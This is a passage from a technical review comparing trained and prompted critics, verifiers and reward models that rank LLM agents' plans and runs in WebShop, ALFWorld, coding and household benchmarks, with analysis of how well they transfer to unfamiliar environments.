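| Prompted critic, 47.0% accurate | 41.4% | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, 76.2% accurate | 43.0% | 70.8 |
| Known rewards | 47.0% | not reported |

A critic that was 29 points more accurate raised success by only 1.6 points. That is eight more purchases out of 500, a difference that could be due to chance.

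The gain is small mainly because few of the choices mattered. Let *e* be the share of tasks on which every candidate works, *m* the share on which some work and others fail, and *s* the chance of picking a working candidate from such a mixed list. Then

$$\text{success}=e+ms$$

A perfect selector has *s* = 1, so *e* + *m* is 47.0%. On the other 53% of instructions, all eight attempts would have failed, so no critic could have helped. Suppose that half the candidates in a mixed list succeed and that the agent without ranking does as well as a random pick. Then *e* + *m*/2 is 39.8%, which makes *m* 14.4% and *e* 32.6%. The prompted critic would have picked a working candidate from 61% of the mixed lists and the fine-tuned critic from 72%. This 11-point improvement on mixed lists becomes 1.6 points over all instructions.

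The difference looks larger as a share of the gain available from perfect selection. The prompted critic achieved 22% of that gain and the fine-tuned critic 44%.

A critic can also gain accuracy by making distinctions that don't affect the choice. Telling a low reward from a middling one improves its score, but neither purchase is likely to be a perfect match. When accuracy is measured across different instructions, a critic can also score better by recognising which instructions are easy.

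The success rates on ALFWorld can't be compared directly, because the two kinds of critic ranked runs by different actors. The prompted critic chose from five runs by text-davinci-002 and raised success from 77.6% to 91.0%. The fine-tuned FLAN-T5 chose from five runs by Llama-2-70B, a weaker actor, and raised success from 41.0% to 77.6%. The fine-tuned critic's gain was almost three times as large, but both critics removed about three fifths of their actor's failures.

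A better prompt for the actor could help as much as a trained critic. With Llama-2-70B in WebShop, adding self-questioning to the prompt raised success from 37.6% to 42.2%. Using FLAN-T5 as the trained critic to rank eight runs without self-questioning also raised it to 42.2%. Combining the two methods raised it to 43.6%.

Prospector's critics are given the environment's real responses, so these results are weak evidence about plans that nobody has carried out. The models are also several generations old, and a current one would probably interpret product pages much better, though it still wouldn't have the hidden attribute list. The comparison mixes the effect of training with the choice of model, because Kim and colleagues report no prompted results for the small models and no fine-tuned results for the large ones. The ARMAP experiment on ScienceWorld, where the trained scorer also had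 only a modest lead, has the same problem.

### CoPiC

Tian and colleagues name Prospector as an example of both approaches they criticise. They say Prospector's trained critics depend on offline expert data, but the critics learned from the actor's own attempts, labelled with rewards from the environment. CoPiC differs from Prospector by continuing to collect new attempts as its scorer and planner improve.

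CoPiC works in a loop:

1. A large language model writes three planning programs in Python. Each program reads the current observation and returns a short plan.
2. A small language model, TinyLlama, scores the three plans.
3. The agent picks one at random, with probabilities equal to the scores, and carries it out. The programs then produce new plans from the new observation.
4. After a batch of episodes, the large model reads a summary of the latest ones and rewrites the programs, while reinforcement learning updates TinyLlama.

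In one printed example, the task is to put a vase in a safe. One program proposes taking a vase from a shelf, another proposes opening a drawer, and the third proposes going to the safe and putting the vase inside. The scorer selects the proposal to open the drawer.

The score is a likelihood normalised for length:

$$\text{score}(p_i)=\frac{e^{\ell_i/W_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/W_j}}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the log-probability of the text of plan *i*, given the task, the observation and the list of candidates, and *W*ᵢ is the number of words in the plan. Before training, the score reflects only how likely the text is. Reinforcement learning then makes plans that lead to reward more likely, so the score becomes a learned preference among the three plans, not an estimate of their value. The scores add up to 1, so they can't show that all three plans are bad.

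TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters, and training changes only a small set of added parameters. In ALFWorld, the system trained on 120 tasks, 20 of each type, and was tested on the 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms. The other two environments were NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game, and a part of the strategy game StarCraft II where the agent must produce a given set of units. The table gives success rates, with total tokens used in brackets, for CoPiC, Prospector, and two agents that plan by writing code, AdaPlanner and REPL-Plan.

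| Agent | ALFWorld | NetHack, three tasks | StarCraft II, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPiC | 99% (1.0M) | 71% (1.1M) | 100% (0.06M) |
| REPL-Plan | 89% (3.3M) | 54% (3.1M) | 58% (0.39M) |
| AdaPlanner | 81% (7.4M) | 60% (3.1M) | 71% (0.36M) |
| Prospector | 75% (9.0M) | 56% (4.8M) | 68% (0.68M) |

Tian and colleagues report that CoPiC averages 20.29% higher success and 79.39% lower token use than the stronger agents in their comparison. TinyLlama accounts for more than half of CoPiC's tokens in ALFWorld and costs far less per token than a large model, so the percentage saved in money is probably larger than the percentage saved in tokens.

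These results don't show which scorer ranks better, because each agent generates its own candidates. Prospector also did much worse here than in its original tests, where it solved 91% of the same ALFWorld tasks with a different language model.

One CoPiC experiment isolates the trained scorer by comparing it with a random choice among the three plans. On ALFWorld tasks that require heating or cooling an object, success was 20% to 60% higher with the scorer, given the same number of attempts, so the scorer had learned something useful. But the preprint never compares it with a prompted language model, so it doesn't test its remark that direct scoring lacks knowledge of the environment.

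Rewriting the programs also accounts for much of CoPiC's performance. With the trained scorer frozen and the programs started from scratch, average success on three types of ALFWorld task rose from 75.60% to 91.44% at the second iteration and 100% at the fourth. As the candidates improve, there are fewer bad plans the scorer could pick.

Tian and colleagues also say that CoPiC identified a useful strategy in NetHack, keeping a pet alive so that it can help the agent defeat monsters later. But the prompt for the planning programs already forbids attacking pets, and two of the printed programs exclude pets when looking for a target. The programs may therefore do more than the scorer to keep the pet alive.

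The ICLR 2026 version, *Code Driven Planning with Domain-Adaptive Selector* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2026), renames the critic a selector and reports an average gain in success of 19.14%. According to an unofficial summary, Paper Notes' *Code Driven Planning with Domain-Adaptive Selector*, it also adds the missing comparison, in which CoPiC had 19.88% higher success and used 27.14% fewer tokens with the trained selector than with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

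If the summary is accurate, this directly supports the first half of CoPiC's claim, at least within CoPiC. However, Paper Notes doesn't break the result down by environment or describe the judge's prompt. A few examples of past outcomes in that prompt might have narrowed the gap. The candidates may also have differed, because the plans the agent carries out affect how the language model rewrites the programs. If each scorer went through the full loop, the better one would also have had better plans to choose from.

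### Coding and computer use

Recent work on coding agents includes larger tests. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) tested one 30-billion-parameter model on the same 43,445 finished runs, before and after training. The runs concerned software issues that were not in the training data, and 66% had succeeded. The last row of the table shows how a scorer would do if it approved every run.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Precision | Failed runs rejected |
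|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, prompted | 57% | 66% | 0.3% |
| After learning from GPT-5.5's explanations | 66% | 78% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning on test results | 78% | 82% | 64% |
| Approve everything | 66% | 66% | 0% |

The prompted model rejected only 51 of 14,704 failed runs. The runs it approved had succeeded no more often than average, so its approval was uninformative. It was less accurate than approving every run would have been, because many of its answers contained no readable verdict.

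The first stage of training left accuracy at 66%, but the scorer had begun to detect failures. Reinforcement learning then reduced the number of good runs it rejected. The final version still approved 36% of failures. On runs from R2E-Gym, one of the three sources, it was 62% accurate, while approving every run would have been 68% accurate.

Training used about 119,000 labelled runs, and the reinforcement learning alone took 533 hours on 128 accelerator chips. Hu and Chong leave a comparison with frontier models for future work. Their experiment shows that training can greatly improve a medium-sized model, but a stronger prompted model might match the result without any labelled runs.

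*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) includes a stronger prompted model and scores actions before the agent takes them. Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, first scores the agent's proposed action. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead; otherwise it proposes alternatives, and a selector picks one. Qwen3.5-4B was trained on 30,000 actions that GPT-5.6 labelled after seeing their immediate results, so the labels are GPT-5.6's judgements rather than final outcomes.

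One experiment, on 202 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, kept the gate the same and changed the selector. The agent ran on MiniMax-M2.7 and solved 68.5% of the tasks without a scorer. The selector was either MiniMax-M2.7 itself, used with a prompt, or the small model that also served as the gate.

| Gate and threshold | Prompted MiniMax-M2.7 selects | Small model selects |
|---|---|---|
| Trained gate, 0.2 | 73.3% ± 2.6 | 72.0% ± 3.8 |
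| Trained gate, 0.3 | 72.6% ± 2.0 | 72.0% ± 2.0 |
| Untrained gate, 0.2 | 71.1% ± 3.5 | 70.6% ± 0.6 |
| Untrained gate, 0.3 | 70.1% ± 1.0 | 72.0% ± 3.0 |

The small selector was trained only in the first two rows, where the prompted model was ahead by 1.3 and 0.7 points, well within the spread. The selectors had few chances to differ, because the gate used them at only 5% to 12% of steps. Their candidates also came from the same source but were not always the same, since two runs diverge once the selectors disagree.

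With the trained gate, total costs were also similar, at 1.29 times the agent's normal cost for the prompted selector and 1.24 or 1.30 times for the trained selector. But Zou and colleagues count the small model as free to run and leave out the cost of training it.

Training the small model improved success very little on the full 500 tasks. With MiniMax as the agent, the success rate was 75.5% for the agent alone, 76.9% with the untrained model as both gate and selector, and 77.2% with the best of three trained versions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the corresponding figures were 72.6%, 73.6% and 74.3%. Training more clearly reduced how often the gate called for alternatives. For MiniMax, this fell from 12.6% to 3.4% of steps, and the added cost fell from 20% to 9%. The thresholds for MiniMax came from 202 of these same tasks, so its results with either version may be slightly too high.

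Scoring more often did not help the prompted model. When MiniMax-M2.7 compared three actions at every step, it solved 75.3% of the tasks, about the same as with no scorer, at 3.35 times the cost. The untrained small model solved 76.4% when it chose at every step, so a larger scorer was not necessarily better.

Prompted scorers can also choose between finished coding runs. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose from three runs of each SWE-bench Verified task, one by Claude Opus 4.5, one by Gemini 3 Flash and one by MiniMax M2.5. Its choices succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a random choice and 84.4% for a perfect selector, so it achieved a quarter of the possible gain over a random choice. Always taking Claude's run would have succeeded 76.8% of the time without a scorer. Zou and colleagues used the same method to choose from three runs by a single agent,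 with the agent's own model as the scorer. This achieved about 6% of the possible gain for MiniMax and 21% for DeepSeek. Neither study had a trained critic rank the same runs, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain could be achieved through training.

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) evaluates judges on code generation, code repair and test writing. Prompted models that reason in writing before they answer clearly outperformed models fine-tuned as judges. One fine-tuned judge, Prometheus-14B, was less than 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. But Claude 3.5, prompted without extended reasoning, also scored below 60%, so the advantage may come from reasoning rather than from the absence of fine-tuning. Judges like Prometheus have also learned to grade answers in general, so their poor results are weak evidence against an estimator trained on outcomes from the environment where it will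 be used.

A developer can also combine the two kinds of scorer. *CODA* (2025), which trains agents to operate a computer through its screen, fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on 4,700 judgements of earlier runs. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the judgements, and CODA kept only those that matched the verified results. The fine-tuned model had higher precision than the original on two outside benchmarks, and combining the two raised precision further. This suggests that the two models make partly different mistakes, although a scorer can also raise its precision by approving fewer runs.

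## Do trained estimators still work in environments they were not trained on?

Most of the trained scorers in these comparisons were tested on tasks much like their training data. Tian and colleagues say that estimators trained on expert data generalise badly to tasks unlike that data. Some published tests support this claim and others contradict it, depending largely on what changed between training and testing.

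### What can change

An estimator trained on putting clean plates in cabinets may meet new objects, such as bowls or plates of an unfamiliar colour. It may have to score longer plans, such as those for putting away four plates. The task may be new, such as heating the plate instead of washing it. The environment may also be new, with different commands and rewards, such as in a move from ALFWorld to WebShop. Or the kitchen and the task may stay the same while a different language model writes the plans.

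New objects, longer plans and new tasks usually leave the environment's rules in place. A closed cabinet still has to be opened before anything goes in. In a new environment, those rules may be irrelevant or wrong. A new planner doesn't affect the rules, but it can change the value of an unfinished plan. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split an estimator's error accordingly:

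$$\hat v-V^{\text{new}}=\left(\hat v-V^{\text{old}}\right)+\left(V^{\text{old}}-V^{\text{new}}\right)$$

Here *v̂* is the estimator's score, *V*ᵒˡᵈ is the value under the planner that produced the estimator's training data, and *V*ⁿᵉʷ is the value under the current planner. If the old planner always washed dirty plates and the new one washes them only half the time, the value of holding a dirty plate falls from 1 to 0.5, so an estimate of 1 that was correct under the old planner is now 0.5 too high.

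Qiao and colleagues measured both terms on visual reasoning problems, not agent plans. When the planner stayed the same, the estimator's errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were much larger on a geometry set left out of training. When a weaker model finished the solutions, the estimator's scores were too high even on familiar problems, and by a larger margin on unfamiliar ones. If the overestimate is similar for every candidate, changing the planner distorts the ranking less than the scores.

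### New colours, more blocks and more rooms

SayCanPay is the clearest example of a trained scorer that failed when its tasks changed. A language model, either Vicuna or Flan-T5, usually proposes six actions at each step. Two small BERT models, trained only on successful expert runs, then score the feasibility and payoff of each action. The system combines the three scores:

$$f(a)=\log\left(p_{\text{likelihood}}\times p_{\text{feasible}}\times p_{\text{payoff}}\right)$$

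At each step, a beam search extends each of its three partial plans with every proposal, then keeps the three with the highest length-normalised total scores. Because planning is offline, the search receives no observations that could be used to detect a bad score along the way.

The feasibility model learns by picking out the expert's next action from a small set:

$$L=-\log\frac{C(h,g,a^{+})}{C(h,g,a^{+})+C(h,g,a^{-}_{1})+C(h,g,a^{-}_{2})}$$

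*C* is the model's score given the history *h* and goal *g*. The positive example *a*⁺ is the expert's next action, *a*⁻₁ is an action from another step of the same run, and *a*⁻₂ is an action from a different run. The labels therefore record what the expert did, and they don't match what was possible if either of the other two actions could also have been taken at that point.

Hazra and colleagues tested plans on familiar tasks and on a shifted set, which had unseen colours of blocks and bowls, more blocks or disks, extra objects and rooms in BabyAI, and unseen tasks in VirtualHome. The table gives success rates with beam search. Each rate is based on 100 tasks, except those for the shifted VirtualHome set, which are based on only 20.

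| Task and language model | Familiar: likelihood alone | Familiar: all three scores | Shifted: likelihood alone | Shifted: with feasibility | Shifted: all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi, Vicuna | 54% | 70% | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| Towers of Hanoi, Flan-T5 | 38% | 50% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Blocks in bowls, Vicuna | 52% | 56% | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| Blocks in bowls, Flan-T5 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 22% | 24% |
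| BabyAI, Vicuna | 72% | 94% | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| BabyAI, Flan-T5 | 1% | 30% | 1% | 28%* | 28% |
| VirtualHome, Vicuna | 48% | 53% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| VirtualHome, Flan-T5 | 30% | 50% | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The figure marked with an asterisk comes from a simpler search that keeps one plan at a time. Beam search with the feasibility score reached 15% there.

The learned scores raised the average of the eight rows from 49% to 63% on familiar tasks but lowered it from 27% to 22% on shifted tasks. Hazra and colleagues describe the learned scores as still helpful overall on the shifted tasks, apart from a noticeable drop in Ravens. More rows did improve than got worse, but the losses on blocks outweigh the gains elsewhere.

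The Flan-T5 result on blocks shows that the feasibility scorer caused the failure. Search using likelihood alone did almost as well after the shift, so the language model was still proposing good plans, and the feasibility score led the search to abandon them. Because the two scores are multiplied, a bad feasibility estimate can easily outweigh a good likelihood. Suppose the right move has a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. If an unfamiliar colour leads the feasibility model to give them 0.05 and 0.6, the products are 0.045 and 0.06, and the search picks the wrong move.

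The training examples may have contributed. Blocks can usually go into bowls in any order, so several moves from the expert's run are possible at once, yet training labels one as right and another as wrong. A model can reduce its loss by learning the expert's usual order instead of which moves are possible. Relying on that order does no harm on tasks that resemble the training runs, but it helps little with new colours and more blocks. Hazra and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they changed the colours and the number of blocks together, so the experiment doesn't show which change hurt performance.

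In BabyAI, Flan-T5's own likelihoods produced one working plan in 100. The learned scores raised this to 30 in 100 on familiar tasks and 28 on shifted ones. When there are more rooms, the agent must still pick up the key before opening a locked door, and the initial description keeps the same form. A scorer that has learned this order can reject many impossible proposals.

Vicuna's success rate in BabyAI fell from 94% to 10%, but the estimators may not be the cause. With likelihood alone, it fell almost as far, from 72% to 9%, and no scorer can choose an action that the language model never proposes. Hazra and colleagues checked this on familiar tasks by adding the correct action and two distractors to every list of proposed actions. With the simpler search, this raised Vicuna's success rate from 50% to 92% on the Towers of Hanoi and from 54% to 75% on blocks. The same test on the shifted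 tasks would have shown which failures came from the planner and which from the scorer.

They hypothesise that the feasibility and payoff models fail to generalise in certain environments. They suggest using larger language models as scorers, using symbolic methods, and comparing a new plan with successful ones in memory.

### Moving to a different environment

A much larger scorer transferred better. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) first compared fine-tuning the actor with using the same training environment to train a reward model that chooses among five of an actor's attempts. The table shows the change in score, in points.

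| Trained on | Actor: same environment | Actor: other two, average | Reward model: same environment | Reward model: other two, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +3.6 | −39.4 | +9.0 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +36.5 | −20.8 | +7.0 | −1.1 |
| ScienceWorld | +20.9 | −38.9 | +14.4 | +2.4 |

Fine-tuning makes familiar commands more probable and unfamiliar ones less probable, and Xia and colleagues suggest this is why the fine-tuned actor does worse in environments it was not trained on. A reward model does not change the actor's commands, so even if its scores are useless, the agent still ends up with one of the actor's own attempts.

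Training doesn't always damage the actor. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised actors' scores in unseen environments by 3.3 points on average for a three-billion-parameter model and 3.4 for a seven-billion-parameter one. Some scores still fell, and the gains were much smaller than in the training environments.

For the main experiment, Xia and colleagues trained three kinds of scorer for comparison:

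- The explicit reward model learns the value of each state by regression on average final rewards from a tree search.
- The implicit reward model learns only from final rewards. Its score for a step is β log(π/π₀), where π is the action's probability under the trained model, π₀ is its probability under a reference model, and β sets the scale.
- The prompted judge reads all five attempts and names the best.

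The training runs came from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Each scorer then chose among five attempts by a Llama-3-8B actor without fine-tuning, in those three environments and six others. These are the average scores for the two groups of environments.

| Selection rule | Three training environments | Six new environments | All nine, weighted by number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable actions, no scorer | 52.5 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
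| Explicit reward model | 60.1 | 56.7 | 61.5 |
| Implicit reward model | 52.6 | 49.3 | 54.7 |
| Prompted judge | 48.0 | 49.8 | 52.1 |

The explicit reward model raised scores by 9.7 points in new environments, compared with 7.6 in its training environments and 8.8 overall. The gains were uneven. Scores on BabyAI, which resembles ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, rose by 18.5 points and accounted for about two thirds of the gain in new environments when each task counts equally. Scores on a maze game rose by 28 points, but it had only 25 tasks. On a set of formal planning puzzles, the score fell from 37.7 to 33.3.

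Xia and colleagues also tested how often each method could identify the state with more progress in pairs from the new environments, where the difference was clear. The explicit model averaged 72% and the prompted judge 62%, even though the judge saw both states together. The judge was more accurate on the planning puzzles and on one of the two tool-use sets. The judge was an eight-billion-parameter model that is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how well direct scoring can work.

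Most of these results concern attempts the agent has already carried out. One variant comes closer to scoring a written plan, because the reward model received only the actions, without the observations or the actor's reasoning. It scored 58.3 overall, which keeps about two thirds of the gain. But the actions still reflect what the agent saw. For example, an agent that opens a second drawer has probably not found the plate in the first.

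Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, obtained much worse transfer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one environment at a time to predict progress towards the goal at every step. The error measure depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and real progress:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A perfect match gives 0, and no correlation gives 0.71.

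| Trained on | Error in the same environment | Average error in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| WebShop | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Blocksworld | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| TextWorld, a text adventure | 0.20 | 0.62 |

The trained models' average error doubled, from 0.29 to 0.60, in environments they were not trained on. Shen and colleagues report a larger average increase, 138%. A rule that ignores the environment and raises the score at each step had an error of 0.54, lower than the transferred models' average. A prompted 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, had an error of 0.32 across the five environments without any training on them. This comparison supports the second half of CoPiC's claim more directly than any other result here, because both kinds of model scored the same trajectories.

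Training on all five environments reduced the small model's error to 0.28, slightly lower than the prompted model's. The prompted model still did better on Blocksworld and TextWorld.

The two studies' results probably differ for several reasons. Shen and colleagues used expert runs as positive examples and random actions as failures, while the AgentRM scorer learned from an agent's own better and worse attempts in three environments. The tests also required different levels of accuracy, since rough scores can be enough to choose the best of five attempts but not to match progress at every step.

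### Reworded and longer household tasks

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) tests VeGAS, a household agent, on instructions and tasks that differ from those in training, but keeps the same simulator and type of action. The agent samples 16 actions at each step. A verifier reads each action with the reasoning behind it, writes its own reasoning, and answers yes or no. It does this five times for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest share of yes answers.

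Expert data contains no failures, so Singhi and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o3 model to invent one failed version of each successful run. The mistakes included fetching the wrong object, using the wrong place and skipping a necessary step. o3 also explained whether each action was correct, so the labels are its judgements rather than outcomes from the simulator.

The policy and the verifier started from the same three-billion-parameter model, except in the last row of the table, where both were four-billion-parameter Gemma models. All the tasks took place in unseen homes.

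| Tasks | Policy alone | With untrained verifier | With trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR, average of eight types | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| LangR, several rearrangements | 64% | 65% | 82% |
| LangR, more objects | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| LangR, objects described indirectly | 59% | 48% | 62% |
| EB-ALFRED, average of six types | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| EB-ALFRED, long tasks | 22% | 24% | 34% |
| EB-ALFRED, objects described by appearance | 48% | 46% | 41% |
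| EB-ALFRED, average, Gemma models | 48% | 48% | 51% |

Training clearly mattered, because the untrained verifier had the same candidates and chance to reason but didn't help on average. The trained verifier helped most on long tasks and tasks with several objects, the kind of change that SayCanPay handled badly with blocks. New objects alone caused no trouble in LangR, where the policy already succeeded 97% of the time. The verifier could also hurt performance on a shifted task, as it did when objects were described by appearance.

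The small untrained VeGAS verifier failed, but strong language models can improve an agent's choices without further training. When Bhandari and colleagues used Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash to choose among an agent's next terminal commands, success improved by 5–10%. Both selectors were better at the tasks than the models proposing the commands, whereas the VeGAS verifier was the same size as the policy it checked.

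Singhi and colleagues also replaced o3 with an eight-billion-parameter model when generating the training data. Success on LangR was 69%, still four points above the policy alone. Removing the camera image from the verifier made no difference on LangR and lowered the score on EB-ALFRED by 1.5 points, probably because the policy's written reasoning already describes the scene. The full method makes 96 model calls per step, but running them in parallel limits the delay to about 8 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for a single action.

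### A planner that the estimator has not seen

In these tests, changing the planner has reduced the benefit of trained estimators less than changing the environment. The AgentRM reward model was trained only on runs by an eight-billion-parameter actor, yet it added 12.6 points to the score of Llama-3-70B. The larger actor may offer better attempts to choose from. The average gain was 19.1 points in the three training environments and 8.1 in the six new ones.

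The VeGAS verifier raised a 72-billion-parameter policy's score on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38%, and the scores of two other large policies from 24% to 35% and from 19% to 23%. None of the three had been trained on household tasks, so the verifier may have supplied knowledge of the environment that they lacked.

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) separately tested the effect of changing the planner. Its scorer reads an agent's actions and observations and predicts whether the run will succeed. Results are given as AUROC, the probability that a successful run scores above a failed one. On unseen tasks, scorers trained on one planner reached 0.858 with that planner and 0.795 with another. Adding a second planner to the training data raised AUROC for an unseen third planner to 0.835, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

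Critics that give advice instead of scores provide indirect evidence. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter critic, Caddie, to write advice that makes a question-answering agent more likely to succeed. Caddie raised the success of three unfamiliar agents by 9 to 13 points with passages supplied and by 1 to 6 points with Wikipedia searches.

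The critics were then tested on customer service and a different kind of web search, again without further training. The critic trained on Wikipedia searches improved the average in all six pairings of task and agent. The critic trained on supplied passages lowered the Qwen3.8-27B agent's web-search success from 48.8% to 44.5%. Another trained critic, Agent-RRM, cut the same agent's success on airline tasks from 74.4% to 49.4%, and a prompted Kimi K3 critic cut it to 62.5%. Training a critic on outcomes did not guarantee useful advice, and neither did using a strong general model.

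### Why some estimators transfer better

Hazra and colleagues favor the size of the base model as the explanation, and this fits the contrast between BERT and AgentRM. But those systems also differ in their training data, their environments and how they use the scores. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, one small model could handle all five environments after training on all five, so its failure after training on one was not simply due to a lack of capacity. None of these studies trained small and large models on the same runs and compared their losses in a new environment, which would be a fair test.

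There is somewhat better evidence that the variety of failures in training affects transfer. For examples of failure, SayCanPay used expert actions put in the wrong place, and Shen and colleagues used random behaviour. A scorer can reject both without being able to recognise a plausible mistake. AgentRM learned from an agent's real attempts and VeGAS from purpose-written plausible errors, and both transferred better. Even a large supply of real failures may not be enough. Hu and Chong suggest that their trained critic missed many failed coding runs because failures vary so much and the signs can be subtle.

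More detailed labels may help too. The AgentRM scorer trained only on ALFWorld transferred worst of the three, and it was the only one that learned from task success alone instead of partial progress. The amount of training data seems to matter less. A version of AgentRM trained on 4,000 states scored 57.6 overall, achieving more than half the gain of the full model, which was trained on 353,000.

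Several successful systems reason before scoring. *WebArbiter*, a seven-billion-parameter scorer for web actions, writes its reasons before choosing between actions. It learned first from another model's reasoning and then by reinforcement learning, and it beat GPT-5 by 9.1 points on a benchmark with four web environments. But AgentRM transferred to new environments with only a numerical output. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) reports results competitive with WebArbiter from a scorer that gives only its answer. That scorer receives a predicted next page for each action, which may provide some of the benefit that other scorers get from written reasoning.

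VeGAS doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. Its untrained verifier used reasoning but didn't help, and Singhi and colleagues did not train one without reasoning.

How an agent uses the scores probably matters as much as the scorer. SayCanPay uses its estimators at every step of a plan that receives no feedback, so a single bad score can ruin the plan. AgentRM chooses once among five finished attempts, so the most a bad score can do is make it pick the worst attempt instead of the best.

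### Remedies

A developer who can collect runs in the new environment can keep training the estimator there, as CoPiC does. This avoids the transfer problem, but the agent has to make its early mistakes in the real setting.

A few labelled runs may be enough without retraining. Gill and colleagues turn each run into a list of numbers and average the lists for successful and failed runs of the new task. A new run's score depends on its distance from each average:

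$$P(\text{success})=\frac{e^{-d_{\text{success}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{success}}}+e^{-d_{\text{failure}}}}$$

A run at distance 1 from the successes and 2 from the failures scores 0.73. With two labelled successes and two labelled failures, the method did at least as well as the best conventional classifier did with eight of each. But it needs examples of both outcomes for every new task, so it cannot help with a task that the agent has never solved.

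Another approach is to remove details that don't carry over. Shen and colleagues use a language model to rewrite observations and goals as lists of objects and attributes. The score is then the similarity between the current state and the goal:

$$r=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G}\max_i\left[\text{sim}(k,i)\times\psi(k,i)\right]$$

*G* is the set of objects in the goal, sim measures whether object *i* is the right kind of thing, and ψ is the average match of its attributes. If the goal is a clean plate in the cabinet and the plate is clean but still in the sink, one of two attributes matches and the score is about 0.5. The error across the five environments was 0.30, against 0.57 when the comparison used raw observations. Ranking actions this way raised an ALFWorld agent's success from 34% to 56%. The method needs no training on outcomes, but scoring an action in advance requires a prediction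 of the resulting state. The score also cannot reflect a requirement that is missing from the method's description of the goal.

Other remedies limit the damage when an estimate is doubtful. Qiao and colleagues train several scorers and give more weight to the lower scores:

$$w_m\propto \alpha_m\,e^{-r_m/\beta}$$

Here *r*ₘ is the score from scorer *m*, αₘ reflects its reliability on similar problems, and a smaller β makes the result more cautious. Suppose two equally reliable scorers give one plan 0.9 and 0.3, and both give another plan 0.5. The plain averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so the first plan ranks higher. With β = 0.5, the first plan's score drops to 0.44 and the second plan ranks higher. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate scores and better selection, but again on visual reasoning problems.

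*Leave It Better Than Found* (2026) shows why the size of a score is not a reliable sign of confidence. In its experiment, one robot leaves an object for another to collect. The value function gave a very high score to a central drop-off area that was absent from the training data, even though the second robot could not pick anything up there. Weighting the value by a measure of unfamiliarity led the first robot to choose a different area. This was a single illustrated case, but it is relevant to the critic that Gao and colleagues tested, which ranked actions more accurately when its values were far apart. Such a gap is useful where developers have checked it against outcomes, but in an unfamiliar place an estimator can produce a large gap and still rank the actions wrongly.

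For a system like SayCanPay, the natural fallback is the language model's likelihood. A weight *w* can control how much the trained scores count:

$$f(a)=\log p_{\text{likelihood}}+w\left(\log p_{\text{feasible}}+\log p_{\text{payoff}}\right)$$

At *w* = 1 this is the original rule, and at *w* = 0 only likelihood remains. In the earlier example with the unfamiliar colour, if we leave out payoff, *w* = 0.5 gives the right move a score of 0.20 and the wrong one 0.08, so the right move scores higher again.

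Hazra and colleagues did not test such a rule, but their results show what it could achieve. Always falling back on likelihood in shifted tasks would restore Flan-T5's 96% success on blocks but lose nearly all of its 28% in BabyAI. Choosing the better of the two rules for each row, with hindsight, would average 34%, compared with 27% for likelihood alone and 22% for all three scores. A developer could approximate that choice by trying both rules on a few tasks. In ten of the shifted block tasks, likelihood alone would probably succeed nine or ten times, and all three scores together two or three times. Ten tasks would be far too few to choose between rules that differ by only a few percentage points, as they did for Vicuna in BabyAI.

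## Can a plan for research be judged before the experiments are run?

Testing two scoring rules on ten tasks is practical when each attempt takes minutes. It is harder with research plans, because a single machine-learning program can run for hours and a whole project can last months. There is often no simulator either, since a program that accurately simulated a new experiment would make the experiment unnecessary. Results also arrive slowly, so an estimator has few outcomes to learn from.

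### Expert opinion and measured results

A judgement about a research plan can be right in two senses. It can agree with what experts think of the plan, or with what happens when somebody carries the plan out. Expert opinion is quicker to collect, and it covers matters such as importance that no single experiment measures. But experts can be wrong about results. Suppose a model picks the plan that would turn out better with probability *a*, experts do so with probability *h*, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree on this share of pairs:

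$$A=ah+(1-a)(1-h)$$

If experts are right 70% of the time, a model that is right 80% of the time agrees with them on only 62% of pairs. Even a model that is always right agrees on only 70%. Poor agreement with experts can therefore come from the model's mistakes, the experts' mistakes or both.

### Learning from programs that have already run

Agents that build machine-learning models usually run every program they write and discard most of them. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee et al.) trains a scorer, called a World Reward Model, to replace most of these runs. The scorer learns from the rewards of real runs and picks a candidate without predicting what its run would look like.

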